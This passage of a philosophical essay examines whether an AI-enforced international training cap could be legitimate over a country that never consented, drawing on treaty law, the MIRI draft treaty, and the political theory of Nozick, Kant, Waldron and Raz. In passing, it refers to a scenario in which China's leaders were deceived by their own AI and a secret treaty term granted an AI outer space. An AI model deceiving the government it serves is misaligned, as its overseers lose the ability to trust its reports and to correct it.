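The law gives the builders little hold over a state that stays out, so they have a strong reason to get C to sign. But under Articles 51 and 52 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a signature obtained by threatening the person who signed has no legal effect, and a treaty obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter's principles is void.

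If economic sanctions pushed C into signing, its signature would probably still be valid. When states negotiated the Convention, a group of mainly developing countries wanted to treat economic and political pressure as coercion too. Western governments resisted, and the conference settled for a separate declaration that condemned such pressure. A year later, the United Nations' *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations* (1970) called the duty not to intervene in other states' affairs an essential condition of living together in peace. But when Nicaragua complained about an American trade embargo, the International Court of Justice found in 1986 that it did not breach that duty.

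Philosophers tend to set stricter conditions for consent than lawyers do. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh 2022) sets out conditions for software agents that need consent from the people they affect. The person consenting must be free of coercion, must not be under the power of whoever wants the consent, and must have true and complete beliefs about what they are agreeing to. Singh also asks whether it is right to rely on the consent of someone desperate. The governments that signed the Consensus-1 treaty would fail the condition about beliefs. In law, they would have to plead error rather than fraud, because the Convention's rule on fraud covers deception by another negotiating state, and China's leaders were deceived by their own AI.

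The November 2025 draft agreement by MIRI's Technical Governance Team gives a good idea of the pressure C would face, because an AI arbiter's builders could offer and withhold much the same things. To attract members, the team recommends offering access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. Poorer countries would also get technical help and a discount on monitoring costs. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and their existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Members would ban imports of AI services developed in those countries. If a country with many advanced chips still refused to join, it could face trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans.

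Suppose C's position would be worth 50 to it with no treaty, 40 as a member and 15 as a holdout under sanctions. C would sign because 40 is better than 15, so its signature would not show that it preferred the treaty to no treaty. The builders may answer that without a treaty everyone would race towards disaster, and C's position would be worth 20, not 50. If so, C would be better off as a member than with no treaty. Whether the builders have made C an offer or a threat therefore depends partly on how dangerous AI is, which experts disagree about.

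The forms of pressure also differ in how much they undermine C's consent. Offering access to a computing cluster is an ordinary inducement. Refusing to sell chips is harder to judge, because nobody owes C chips and they might be dangerous there. But if the members control the whole supply, C cannot buy chips elsewhere, which gives the members the kind of power over C that worries Singh. A visa ban on C's officials would be the hardest to defend, since it would do little for safety except by pressuring C's government to sign.

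### What C would be signing

Scher and colleagues start with a council of two partly for the reasons of power and flexibility already mentioned, and partly because AI changes quickly and technical limits may have to change with it. They also want the agreement to resist short-term pressure to relax the limits, so either council member can block a relaxation. They leave the council's final membership to negotiation because they expect other strong states, including the remaining permanent members of the Security Council, to join only on terms that suit them.

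Under Article XIV of the draft, amendments take effect as soon as the council's members agree on them, which disadvantages parties without a seat. Those parties may send recommendations, which the council need not adopt, and may attend a review conference every three years. Normally an amendment does not bind a party that rejects it, but the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* lets a treaty provide otherwise. C would therefore be accepting both today's cap and any cap that Washington and Beijing later preferred.

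Acting quickly does not seem to require a two-member council. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the treaty, appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose authors also work at MIRI. It has a council of fifteen, with seats for the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten for states elected by region. The council mostly decides by majority, so the elected states could outvote all five permanent members. A conference in which every party has one vote sets overall policy and elects the ten. In an emergency, the director-general can immediately change the training cap for thirty days, as in the two-member version. The smaller council might still be more acceptable to the United States and China, because neither could lose a vote, but that argument rests on what powerful states will accept rather than on how fast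 AI moves.

Refusing to sign would not free C from the cap either, since Article XII of the draft also allows attacks on non-members. Under Article II, anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to be aiming at superintelligence, so C's project would count as dangerous even though its engineers have no such aim. Scher and colleagues base such attacks on the right of self-defence, which they stretch to cover pre-emptive action against a threat that has not yet appeared. Many lawyers would dispute this, since the Charter refers to self-defence against an armed attack.

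C also could not freely leave after signing. Article XV lets a party withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During the twelve months' notice, it must place its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under control that the council approves, or make them permanently unusable. After withdrawing, it can still be attacked under Article XII. Scher and colleagues want such barriers because North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build nuclear weapons. The barriers make sense as a way to prevent a repeat, but they make C's continued membership weak evidence that it still agrees.

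If C joined, it would get some chips and a chance to explain itself before anyone acted, but joining would not affect whether it could train its model. That makes it hard to say what C's consent is for. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin raised this problem for Locke in the 1960s. As Singh recounts, Locke held that laws bind only people who consent, but he then counted everyone who lives in a country as consenting. The same rule therefore binds people whether or not they agree, and Pitkin concluded that consent had become an empty idea. She thought we should ask instead whether the government is a good one.

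### Consent that nobody gave

Locke's idea of tacit consent was that someone who merely travels on a country's roads agrees to obey its laws while there. The builders could likewise argue that C agrees to the arbiter by buying compliant chips, by enjoying the peace that the arbiter keeps, or by failing to object. David Hume's objection still seems decisive. He argued that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep does not accept the captain's authority by staying on board, since his only alternative is to jump into the sea and drown. C is worse off, since it has no way at all to leave the reach of an arbiter that covers the whole world.

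Silence can amount to agreement. If the chair of a meeting proposes a new time and asks for objections, people who say nothing have agreed to it, provided they heard the question and could have objected without suffering for it. The enforcer's builders could likewise give every state a year to opt out. But for silence to count as agreement, the cap could not apply to states that opted out, and exempting them would defeat the builders' purpose.

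Hypothetical consent is what someone would have agreed to if asked. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because the patient would almost certainly say yes. Similarly, the builders could say that any reasonable government that understood the danger would accept the arbiter. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before you learned that it was valuable, that would not entitle anyone to force you to sell it at that price on Wednesday. The surgeon also has a better excuse than the builders, because the patient cannot answer, while C's government can and has said no.

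Whether the imaginary C would accept the builders' arbiter also depends on the alternatives. If the only alternative is an unrestrained race, a reasonable outsider might well accept the arbiter. If it could also choose an arbiter that outsiders helped to design, it would choose that one, so the builders can get the answer they want by leaving that option out.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund proposed an idea he called normative consent. In his example, a flight attendant tells an unhurt passenger to help the injured after a plane crash, and the passenger refuses to accept her orders. Estlund argues that the refusal does not count because it was wrong, and that the passenger has the same duty to obey as if he had agreed. Estlund notes that we already disregard some consent, such as a yes given at gunpoint, so perhaps we should disregard some refusals too.

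This suits the builders better than the other substitutes for consent because it does not require pretending that C agreed. If uncontrolled AI might kill everyone and a worldwide cap would prevent it, C may have no right to refuse. But the flight attendant's case is unusually clear, because the need is obvious, she knows what to do, and nobody else is there to do it. The builders are the only people offering an arbiter partly because they kept others out of the project. It might be wrong for C to reject all limits, yet reasonable for it to reject this one and ask to take part. Someone also has to decide whether C's refusal is wrong, and the builders are badly placed to judge.

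Even if C had a duty to obey the cap, the builders would need a further argument to justify using their machine to disable C's data centre. Estlund himself distinguishes the authority to give orders from the permission to enforce them. Suppose a man could save his brother's life by giving blood, at no risk to himself, and refuses out of spite. His refusal is wrong, but most of us would not let the doctors tie him down and take the blood. The builders may have a stronger case for force, since C's computers matter less than a man's body and far more than one life may be at stake. But that case would rest on the danger to others rather than on C's consent.

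### Who signs for a people

Even if C signs, the arbiter will govern C's people, most of whom have not signed anything. This makes little difference in international law, which treats the state as the party and normally allows a head of state to commit it. If a government breaks its own law on making treaties when it joins one, Article 46 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* lets the state escape the treaty on that ground only if the breach was obvious to other states and the law was of fundamental importance. A later government of C might have a case if the constitution plainly required a vote in parliament and the general who rules C skipped it, but it would have none if he had already rewritten the constitution to let himself sign alone.

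Other states have good reasons for this rule. They could hardly make treaties if they had to investigate every foreign government's mandate, and people under dictators also benefit from ceasefires and agreements on disease. But the rule can reward the wrong people. The philosopher Thomas Pogge argues that if anyone who seizes a country can borrow in its name, seizing it becomes more attractive, and its people must repay the debt. An arbiter treaty that gave computing power to whoever signed would work the same way, and the general might use it to watch his opponents.

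Because the general signed, he cannot complain when the arbiter enforces the cap against his own government's project. But his signature does not waive the objections of a doctor in C who wanted the model for a clinic. Buchanan and Keohane argued that an illegitimate ruler cannot hand over a right to rule, because he has none. The same problem arises among the builders. China has no national elections in which voters could replace the government, so its participation does not show that its people agreed to anything.

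Elected governments have a better claim to sign for their people, because those people chose them and can remove them. But an election fought over taxes and hospitals gives a government little authority to sign a treaty that later voters cannot undo. Switzerland is more careful, and its constitution requires a referendum before the country joins an organisation for collective security. About three-quarters of voters rejected UN membership in 1986, and about 55 percent approved it in 2002. The earlier refusal makes the later approval more convincing, because Switzerland stayed out for sixteen years and suffered little for it. A strict follower of Locke would say that even the 2002 vote did not bind the 45 percent who lost, but on any less demanding view it is about as strong as a country's consent can be.

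Indigenous peoples have pressed for their own standard of consent, because the states that sign for them often took their land without asking. The UN General Assembly endorsed this standard in the 2007 Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which it adopted by 143 votes to 4. Under Article 19, before a state adopts laws or measures that may affect Indigenous peoples, it must consult them through their own representatives to obtain their "free, prior and informed consent". Consent is free if it is given without coercion or manipulation, prior if it is given before the decision, and informed if the people giving it know what the measure involves. The Declaration is not a treaty. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand voted against it, though all four later supported it.

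Getting free, prior and informed consent from the Sámi, for example, who live in northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, would demand a lot of the builders. Consent would not be prior if Norway ratified an arbiter treaty before consulting the Sámi Parliament. It might not be fully informed if the builders kept the arbiter's detection methods secret. If Norway faced sanctions for staying out, it is doubtful how freely anyone in the country, Sámi or not, could consent.

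Governments and Indigenous organisations disagree about what happens when an Indigenous people refuses consent. Many governments read "in order to obtain" as a duty to seek consent in good faith, not as a veto. The Sámi number perhaps 80,000 to 100,000, and it would be hard to justify letting any group of that size block a rule that protects eight billion people. But an arbiter treaty would also require decisions about where to put the monitored data centres, and northern Scandinavia attracts them with its cold air and cheap hydropower. A data centre on reindeer pasture would burden the Sámi in a way that a worldwide cap would not. The builders could put it elsewhere, so their safety argument does not justify overriding a Sámi refusal.

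## Arguments for enforcing the rules without consent

The builders' strongest argument for restraining Country C without its agreement is that if an AI trained there ran out of control, no country could move out of its way, whereas the builders could move a data centre off Sámi pasture. Similarly, if a man keeps explosives in his flat, his neighbours may remove them, even if he never signed the building's rules and has had no accident so far. Because this argument doesn't rely on C's consent, the builders don't need to explain, as Estlund did, why a refusal might not count.

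Scher and colleagues rely on this argument when they would allow attacks on non-members, since their draft treats superintelligence developed anywhere on earth as a threat to every party. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of AI researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 percent or more, assuming that somebody builds AI that outperforms people at every task. One project would carry only part of that risk, but even a small part would be enough to justify stopping it. If C's project had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8.3 billion people, the expected toll would be 8,300 deaths, and most governments would close a chemical plant that dangerous without its owner's consent.

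The argument depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure. If the probability is one in a billion, the expected toll falls to about eight deaths, and many ordinary industries kill more people than that. Whoever estimates the probability therefore largely decides whether enforcement is justified. The same argument also applies to every country. If a builder ran a project as dangerous as C's, C would be equally justified in stopping it, and only C's weakness would prevent it from doing so. The draft treaty partly avoids this problem because its halt also binds the United States and China.

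As Simmons's account suggested, a permission to stop dangerous runs does not include a right to forbid harmless ones. Builders need a further argument if they want to set a general cap, judge who has broken it and punish violators. Robert Nozick, Immanuel Kant, Jeremy Waldron and Joseph Raz each offer an argument that does not depend on C's consent.

### An agency that pays for what it forbids

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes how an enforcer could, without violating anyone's rights, come to control people who never hired it. He starts with people who have no government. They have the right to defend themselves and punish those who wrong them, but doing so is dangerous, so most pay an agency to do it. The agencies fight or merge until one agency, or a federation of them, dominates the territory. A few independents still prefer to enforce their own rights.

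Some of these independents use bad methods, such as consulting tea leaves to decide who is guilty. Anyone may resist punishment by such a method, so the agency may resist it on its clients' behalf. It announces which methods it considers reliable and fair, and punishes anyone who uses another method on a client. The agency claims no special right, because an independent may also resist the agency's methods if they are unreliable, but in practice only the agency is strong enough to act on its own judgement. Nozick calls this a "de facto monopoly".

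The independents can no longer threaten to punish a client who robs them, so Nozick requires the agency to compensate them. He expects the cheapest way to do this will be to protect them against the agency's own clients. The agency then controls the use of force in its territory and protects everyone there, which effectively makes it a state. By the same reasoning, an arbiter that left C unable to defend itself would have to protect C, especially against the builders.

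This duty follows from what Nozick calls the principle of compensation. People who forbid an activity that only might cause harm must make up for the disadvantage they impose. His main example is an epileptic whom others forbid to drive. The man might have driven all his life without hurting anyone, and he is badly off without a car in a society built around cars. Those who are safer with him off the road owe him the cost of taxis, minus what he would have spent on a car. They owe him this because driving is an important activity that almost everyone does. Playing Russian roulette on other people is not such an activity, so those who forbid it owe no compensation.

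### What the builders would owe C

Suppose C's banned project has a 1 percent chance of causing damage of 30,000 abroad, an expected harm of 300. The project is worth 100 to C. Of this, 70 would come from selling the model to other countries and 30 from better public services of a kind that most countries already have. The table's figures are relative to a world with no project and no payment.

| Outcome | C | Everyone else |
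|---|---|---|
| The project goes ahead | 100 | −300 |
| A ban with no payment | 0 | 0 |
| A ban with compensation for disadvantage | 30 | −30 |
| A ban with full compensation | 100 | −100 |

Full compensation leaves C as well off as if it had carried out the project, so the others pay 100. They are still 200 better off than if the project had gone ahead. Compensation for disadvantage covers only what C lacks compared with a normal country, which here is the 30 in public services. C bears the 70 in lost sales. Nozick takes the same view of a manufacturer whose neighbours forbid a profitable but dangerous process. If the manufacturer has other ways to make a good living, losing the most profitable one is not a disadvantage in Nozick's sense.

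C might demand more than 100, since the others would gain from any deal that cost them less than 300. In an ordinary sale, the two sides would settle on a price in between. Nozick denies that C may bargain like this, because the others would be buying only relief from a danger that C created. If C had drawn up the project just to sell its cancellation, it would be running something like a protection racket, and the others might owe it nothing.

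One objection to the narrower payment is that it is an arbitrary compromise, since C seems to deserve the full 100 if it has a right to carry out the project and nothing if it doesn't. Nozick replies that people may have a right to forbid something only if they compensate for it. He thinks this gives due weight both to the danger and to the chance that C would have harmed nobody, though he admits some discomfort about using a principle whose details he had not worked out. In this example, the builders could compensate C with a model that works well in its national language instead of money. That might cost them little, since a halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose would leave existing models in use.

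### If the builders keep similar projects

The case for the ban becomes much weaker if the United States and China continue projects like C's. Training such a model then starts to look more like driving than Russian roulette, because the leading countries all do it. C's disadvantage also grows. The manufacturer had little to complain about because his competitors' best options happened to be safe, whereas C's competitors would be selling the products of dangerous projects while C could not. The 70 in lost sales therefore arguably counts too, which raises the compensation towards 100.

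The builders would also have to explain why C should be the one to stop. Suppose each of the three projects carries an expected harm of 300 and the world can tolerate a total of 600. The builders might argue that their two projects have used up the allowance. Nozick discusses a similar case, in which many independents each do something slightly risky and only the total is dangerous. He holds that others may act against the combined risk, but that nobody is entitled to choose who may continue. The independents could agree to draw lots for a limited number of permits, which would be fairer than leaving the choice to an arbiter designed by two of the three competitors.

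The builders may say that their own projects are safer. If theirs carried an expected harm of 10 each and C's carried 300, they could forbid C's and keep their own, just as people who forbid an epileptic to drive may go on driving. But they would have to prove that their projects are safer. Nozick holds that a person may resist a system of enforcement until he has seen enough information to judge that it is reliable and fair. He also holds that nobody may punish a person without first establishing guilt from the best available position for judging it. An arbiter that disabled C's data centre because of a count of operations would be acting on evidence that the run was large, not that it was dangerous.

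Nozick's reasoning also rules out a kind of ban that the builders would probably want. If a neighbour spins a roulette wheel with a 2.5 percent chance of inflicting the damage of a war on you, you may stop him. But you may not stop him from arming himself, even if that creates the same chance of war, because he would still have to decide to attack. So the arbiter could stop C's run because the AI might escape its makers, but not because the general who rules C might later order it to attack someone. Nozick accepts that waiting may leave the others in a weaker position when the attack comes. Fear of this drove A to strike at B before B grew stronger, but Nozick's principle gives neither of them a right to act on that fear.

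The most serious problem with borrowing Nozick's argument is that almost everyone in the territory had hired his agency, whereas an American–Chinese arbiter would act for at most 21 percent of humanity. An agency has only the powers its clients give it, and Nozick concedes that it has no more right to be the dominant one than a restaurant has to your custom. Any special claim it has to punish wrongdoers comes from the number of people it acts for.

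*Note on Anarchy, State, and Utopia* objects that Nozick also takes the agency's territory for granted, although clients and non-clients can come into conflict at any distance. A dangerous AI arguably makes the whole planet one territory. But then the builders would owe protection to everyone they had left unable to defend themselves, which is a far larger job than enforcing a cap.

Anarchists reject an earlier step in the argument. Eric Mack, in an essay also called *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, recounts the economist Murray Rothbard's complaint that even a minimal state can exist only by violating people's rights. Someone who agrees with Rothbard will not think that compensation solves the problem, just as a stranger who takes your car without asking isn't excused by leaving you its full price.

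### A will that includes everyone

Kant's reason for requiring a common authority also limits who can provide one. Suppose I fence off a field and declare it mine, claiming to put everyone else under a duty to keep out. You and I are equally free, so neither of us can bind the other by his decision alone. This is true even if we both mean well, because each of us will still do what seems right to him. Only a will we both share can settle who owns the field. Kant concludes that I may compel you to enter a legal order with me, in which common laws and judges replace our own opinions.

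In *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, Waldron (1993) applies Kant's reasoning to people spread across the world. He argues that they should first form a legal order with their near neighbours, with whom they clash most often, and extend it as their dealings expand. Advanced AI greatly expands those dealings, since a training run in C might endanger a village on another continent. On Kant's reasoning, neither C nor the enforcer's builders can insist on being the only judge of how much risk C may impose on that village.

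The joint will of two powers is still a private will in the relevant sense. Kant came close to discussing this case in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). Explaining how people acquire land, he remarks that a will shared by two parties but still particular to them counts as one-sided, and so cannot obligate everyone. An agreement between Washington and Beijing can bind them both, but for C it is a foreign decision, and it would still be one if Britain, France and Russia joined.

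Kant offers the builders a better argument than collecting signatures would. He judged whether a law was just by asking whether a whole people could possibly agree to it, not whether they had voted for it. His example of a law that fails this test is one that makes a particular class the hereditary rulers. He also expected that lawful government would usually begin with force. So the builders could argue that an imposed cap expresses a will that includes C, provided that C could have agreed to it as an equal. A cap that applied equally to every country might pass this test, but one that allowed the builders ten times as much computing as C would look a lot like a hereditary privilege.

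Kant's idea of provisional right might give the builders some authority. He held that people without a common government may still have a provisional claim to what they possess, as long as they hold it in a way that prepares for such a government. By analogy, the builders could hold back dangerous projects until a common authority exists, but they would have to avoid steps that it could not undo. They could suspend C's run and seal its chips, but they should not destroy the chips, make the cap permanent or divide outer space among themselves. They would also have to work towards the common authority. If no talks were under way and the builders had no plan to start any, their own authority would in effect be permanent.

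However, Kant did not apply this argument to states in the same way. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he wrote that a state already has a lawful constitution at home, so other states may not force it into a larger one. He proposed a voluntary league with no power to coerce its members. The builders could reply that he was thinking of states that might go to war, which others can deter or fight, while an AI that had escaped might be impossible to fight. That reply seems fair, but it justifies stopping projects that might produce such an AI, which the argument from danger already justified. It does not justify forcing C to accept the arbiter as its judge in anything else.

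### A duty to support just institutions

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that we all have a natural duty to comply with just institutions that "exist and apply to us", whether or not we have promised to. If so, the builders could claim C's obedience simply by making the arbiter just. But Rawls says little about what makes an institution apply to someone. Simmons imagined an institute in Montana that helps philosophers, shares its benefits fairly and one day sends him a bill for his dues, and he denied that he would owe it anything.

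Waldron tries to defend the idea by asking whose claims an institution exists to settle. A father who divides a cake equally among his five children does no wrong to the child watching over the fence, if that child has had cake at home, because the rule applies only to his own children. Similarly, New Zealand's tax system exists to treat the people of New Zealand fairly in relation to one another, so they are insiders to it and a person living in France is an outsider. *Philosophy 33*, a set of Pomona College course notes, says that insiders have to accept how the institution interprets and enforces the rules, while outsiders only have to refrain from undermining it.

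Outsiders can do wrong by obstructing an institution they never agreed to support. In 1985 French agents bombed the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour and killed an activist. French officials then obstructed the police investigation, and many people believe they urged the agents to lie in court. Waldron points out that theories of consent cannot explain why the obstruction was wrong, because officials in Paris had never agreed to support New Zealand's courts. He thinks it was wrong because everyone has a duty not to undermine just institutions anywhere.

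C could be an insider in Waldron's sense even though it had no part in building the arbiter. It would be one if the arbiter existed partly to do justice to C, for example by weighing C's need for a language model against the safety of people abroad. C would then have a duty to obey the arbiter, provided that the arbiter was just and effective and there was good reason to prefer it to any rival. But Waldron adds that most of us think an institution is just only if the people under it can settle their disagreements about justice by some form of voting, and an arbiter that gave C no vote would not meet that condition.

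The arbiter might instead exist only to enforce a bargain between the builders and treat C simply as a source of danger. In that case C is an outsider in Waldron's sense and owes no obedience to the cap. C should still not bribe inspectors in Shanghai or sabotage the arbiter's chips in Texas, but it would do nothing wrong by training a safe model at home. The builders must therefore either change the arbiter to take C's claims seriously or lose any right to C's obedience.

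Even the duty not to interfere has an exception. Waldron imagines a Bangladeshi who disrupts a rich country's scheme for sharing wealth among its own citizens, hoping to bring about a global scheme that would include him. Waldron suggests there may be no moral basis for condemning the disruption. C might likewise have good grounds to obstruct the builders' arbiter if that made a fairer one more likely, but not if C only wanted to be left alone.

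Waldron replies to Simmons that the institute in Montana works fairly but does nothing that justice requires, since philosophers have no special right to help. If it were the only effective body helping homeless people get what justice entitles them to, perhaps we would have to pay, though he admits that this is uncomfortable. Justice surely requires preventing a catastrophe, so Simmons's complaint is weak against a ban on catastrophic projects, though much stronger against an arbiter that also settles trade disputes because its builders find that convenient.

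Waldron's argument is also weaker here because he discusses only what we owe to just institutions and leaves unjust and partly just ones for another time. Two rivals drafting a settlement to suit themselves are unlikely to produce a perfectly just arbiter. He also thinks an institution's unchallenged dominance is usually a good enough reason to support it over its competitors. That makes sense for a country that needs one set of traffic rules and could live with any of several. But the builders could first make their arbiter dominant and then cite its dominance as the reason to support it.

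### Authority as a service

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz treats authority as a service to the people under it. His model is an arbitrator who settles a dispute between two people. She weighs the reasons that already applied to them, and her decision replaces their own weighing. Under his normal justification thesis, a body normally has authority over people if they would better follow the reasons that apply to them by obeying it than by deciding for themselves. Those reasons include moral ones, so C has to consider the lives of people abroad as well as its own prosperity.

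Suppose C plans 20 large training runs, two of which would end in disaster, though nobody knows which two. C's own regulator would block one of the dangerous runs and one harmless run. The arbiter would block both dangerous runs and four harmless ones. If a disaster counts as a loss of 100 and a blocked harmless run as a loss of 10, C loses 100 + 10 = 110 by relying on its regulator and 4 × 10 = 40 by obeying the arbiter. But C gets this benefit only if it obeys even when its regulator is sure that the arbiter has made a mistake, because otherwise it is relying on the regulator again.

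Authority of this kind depends on who is subject to it. Raz noted that a government might have authority over most people about the safety of medicines, but not over an expert pharmacologist. The arbiter might have authority over C but not over a country whose engineers judged the risks better than the arbiter did. Buchanan and Keohane's condition of comparative benefit requires an institution to do better than the alternatives overall, whereas Raz's test has to be met for each party subject to the authority and each kind of decision.

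Raz later added that authority is legitimate only where getting the decision right matters more than making it oneself. An AI might choose better spouses for us than we would, but most of us would still want to choose our own. C's people could reasonably want to decide for themselves how their schools use AI or which language their public services use. But they could hardly say that making their own decision about whether to endanger everyone else matters more than getting it right.

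Critics such as the philosopher Stephen Darwall object that knowing best does not give anyone a right to obedience. If a financial adviser understands my pension far better than I do, I would be foolish to ignore her, but I don't owe her obedience, and she may not move my money without permission. Similarly, C could have a strong reason to take an excellent arbiter's advice, and the arbiter could still have no right to disable C's data centre. Raz's defenders can answer that my pension is my own business, while C's training runs put others at risk. That is true, but the right to use force then seems to come from the danger to others rather than from the arbiter's good judgement.

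C would also struggle to tell whether the arbiter did better. The figures for the 20 runs are hypothetical. In practice, C would see that the arbiter had blocked six runs but would not know which of them, if any, had been dangerous, because the record would be the same if all six had been harmless.

### How wide a mandate each argument supports

The reason the enforcer has authority over an excluded country also limits what it may do there. If the country has to obey because its projects might kill people abroad, that reason gives the enforcer no authority over how the country runs its courts.

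The narrowest mandate would be to stop projects that carry a serious risk of catastrophe. The argument from danger supports this without any of the four theories, and C could dispute only the size of the risk and the force used. A general cap on training needs more support. Nozick's principle probably comes closest to justifying one, if the builders obey the same cap, compensate C and can show that a more precise test would not work. That last condition becomes harder to meet as people get better at telling dangerous training runs from harmless ones.

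Even a narrow ban might require broad powers of inspection. If C's hospitals, banks and army all run on AI, an arbiter that checks every large data centre could learn nearly everything about the country. The builders could reduce this problem by designing the arbiter to ignore or delete anything unrelated to forbidden training runs. If it also reported C's tax evaders, it would exceed any authority justified by the danger of those runs.

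The theories differ more about what else the arbiter might do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* sums up the minimal state's job as protecting life, liberty, property and contract. On that view, an arbiter might repel an invasion of C, but it could not tax rich countries to give poor ones a share of the gains from AI, except as compensation for what it had forbidden. Waldron's natural duty could support such a tax, since justice might well demand it. But the arbiter would then have to be just about wealth as well as safety, and people disagree far more about how to distribute wealth justly. Kant's argument could in principle extend to every dispute that people cannot avoid, including disputes over land and debts, but only for an authority that represents them all. Two builders acting provisionally could claim little more than the power to keep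 such disputes from turning into disasters.

Raz's account could support the widest mandate, which is a reason for caution when applying it to an AI. His test limits the authority of human governments because they do many things badly. An AI that made better decisions than people about medicine, taxes and war would gain authority over each, and eventually become a general government that nobody had chosen. The only limit would be the value of people deciding for themselves. Raz gives no formula for weighing that value, and an arbiter that weighed it would be setting the limits of its own power.

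None of these arguments would have justified the secret terms of Consensus-1, because nobody's safety required giving Deep-2 half of outer space. The builders may want their arbiter to enforce a division of territory or markets as well as a ban on dangerous projects, and their consent may give it the authority to hold them to that division. But their consent would not oblige C to respect the division just because the same arbiter also enforces the ban.

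## Who should have a say and how votes could be shared

On both Kant's and Waldron's arguments, an arbiter would have more authority over Country C if C's people had a share in the arbiter's decisions. That share could range from observer status to a power to block new rules, and could belong to C's government or directly to its people. The builders cannot settle who should have a share by holding a vote, because they would first have to decide who may vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem and have proposed two main answers.

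Under the all-affected principle, anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). Under the all-subjected principle, only people whom a rule binds or coerces should have a say in it. *A Proposed Solution to the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Miglino, 2021) describes a long tradition, going back to Rousseau, in which the people who must obey a coercive rule should also be its authors. If a town lets a new bakery open, the owner of the old one may lose customers, but nobody has coerced him, so he has a claim to a say only under the all-affected principle.

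### An engineer, a doctor and a nurse

The all-affected principle gives an engineer in country C a say in the training cap, because the cap affects her if she wants to build a larger model. But her project could also endanger a nurse in Ohio, so by the same principle the nurse should have some say in C's AI policy. C therefore cannot claim that its training runs concern only its own people.

Whether the cap subjects the engineer to anything depends on whether subjection includes coercion or only being bound by law. If only law counts, she may not be subjected at all, because C never joined the treaty. The builders could then deny her a say by claiming no authority over C and disabling its data centre anyway. That seems absurd, which is a good reason to count coercion as well.

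Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, does count coercion. He argues that border controls threaten foreigners with force, so a democracy must justify its borders to foreigners as well as citizens, and may not set them alone. An arbiter that threatens data centres everywhere would need the same kind of justification. The political theorist David Miller objected that immigration controls are not coercive, because they stop people from doing one thing and leave them free to do many others. Abizadeh (2010) answered him in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*. Whoever is right about borders, Miller's objection is weaker here, because someone turned away at one border can often apply to another country, but the engineer has nowhere else to train her model.

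The Kurdish doctor will probably never train a large model, but she may still be subject to the cap, just as a law against insider trading applies to people who own no shares. Her difficulty is that governments would vote. There are perhaps 30 to 40 million Kurds, and they are a minority in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria. If each state cast one vote and followed its own majority, a position every Kurd supported could win none of those four votes, while Iceland's 400,000 people would have one vote. Both principles are about people rather than governments, so giving Iraq a vote would not by itself satisfy either.

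The nurse in Ohio already helps choose one of the builders. If everyone in the world had an equal say, Americans together would have about 4 percent of the vote, far less than an American government would accept. If the builders exempted themselves from the cap, however, she would no longer be subject to it, and the all-subjected principle alone would leave the decision to the foreigners bound by the cap. If they chose a very high cap, it might endanger her without coercing her.

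Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that the all-subjected principle needs the all-affected principle as a supplement and might be best treated as part of it. That seems right for an arbiter, because people need a say in what it permits as well as what it forbids.

### Almost everyone voting on almost everything

The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone a decision affects, but whom it affects depends on what is decided, which depends partly on who takes part. Suppose the builders discuss only a cap on training and never consider sharing their computing power. People who would have gained from sharing then look unaffected, but only because no participant raised the option. Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, therefore argued for including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. He accepted that this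 would give virtually everyone in the world a vote on virtually everything.

That would be a strange way to make local decisions, such as setting a village library's opening hours. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but objects that the principle then cannot draw boundaries between groups of voters, which was its original purpose. This is a serious problem for a theory of states, but a smaller one for an arbiter that governs the whole planet, because it has no boundary to draw.

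According to the same paper, the principle also excludes people. If a decision about a data centre in northern Norway affects only people living nearby, neither Norwegians in Oslo nor the builders should have a vote on it. The builders might find this exclusion harder to accept than giving everyone else a vote on the cap.

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask which interests should count, and whether a decision must actually, probably or only possibly affect them. For C's training run, the answer greatly changes who gets a vote. The run might kill all 8.3 billion people, but if it proves harmless, it will affect hardly anyone abroad. Nobody can use actual effects to decide who votes, because they are known only afterwards. Counting possible effects would give almost everyone a vote. Counting probable effects would be a compromise, but the builders and C disagree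 about how probable those effects are.

Even if everyone in the world had a claim to vote, someone would have to run the election, and billions of people live under governments that control the news and could falsify the count. A worldwide vote on the cap might therefore give the general who rules C control of tens of millions of votes.

### Votes in proportion to stakes

If people deserve a say in a decision because it affects their interests, it is not obvious why they should all have an equal say. In 2010, the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. Angell and Huseby defend a strict version, in which the weight of a person's vote depends only on how much that decision affects her, regardless of her weight in other decisions.

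Suppose the data centre in C also holds the country's hospital records, and the arbiter proposes to shut it for a month. The shutdown would lower the well-being of each of C's 50 million people by 8 units. It would also make a billion people abroad slightly safer, raising the well-being of each by 0.1 units. C would lose by a billion to 50 million if all votes were equal, but would win by 400 million to 100 million if votes were weighted by stakes. Weighting could protect the Sámi in the same way if a distant majority wanted a data centre on their pasture.

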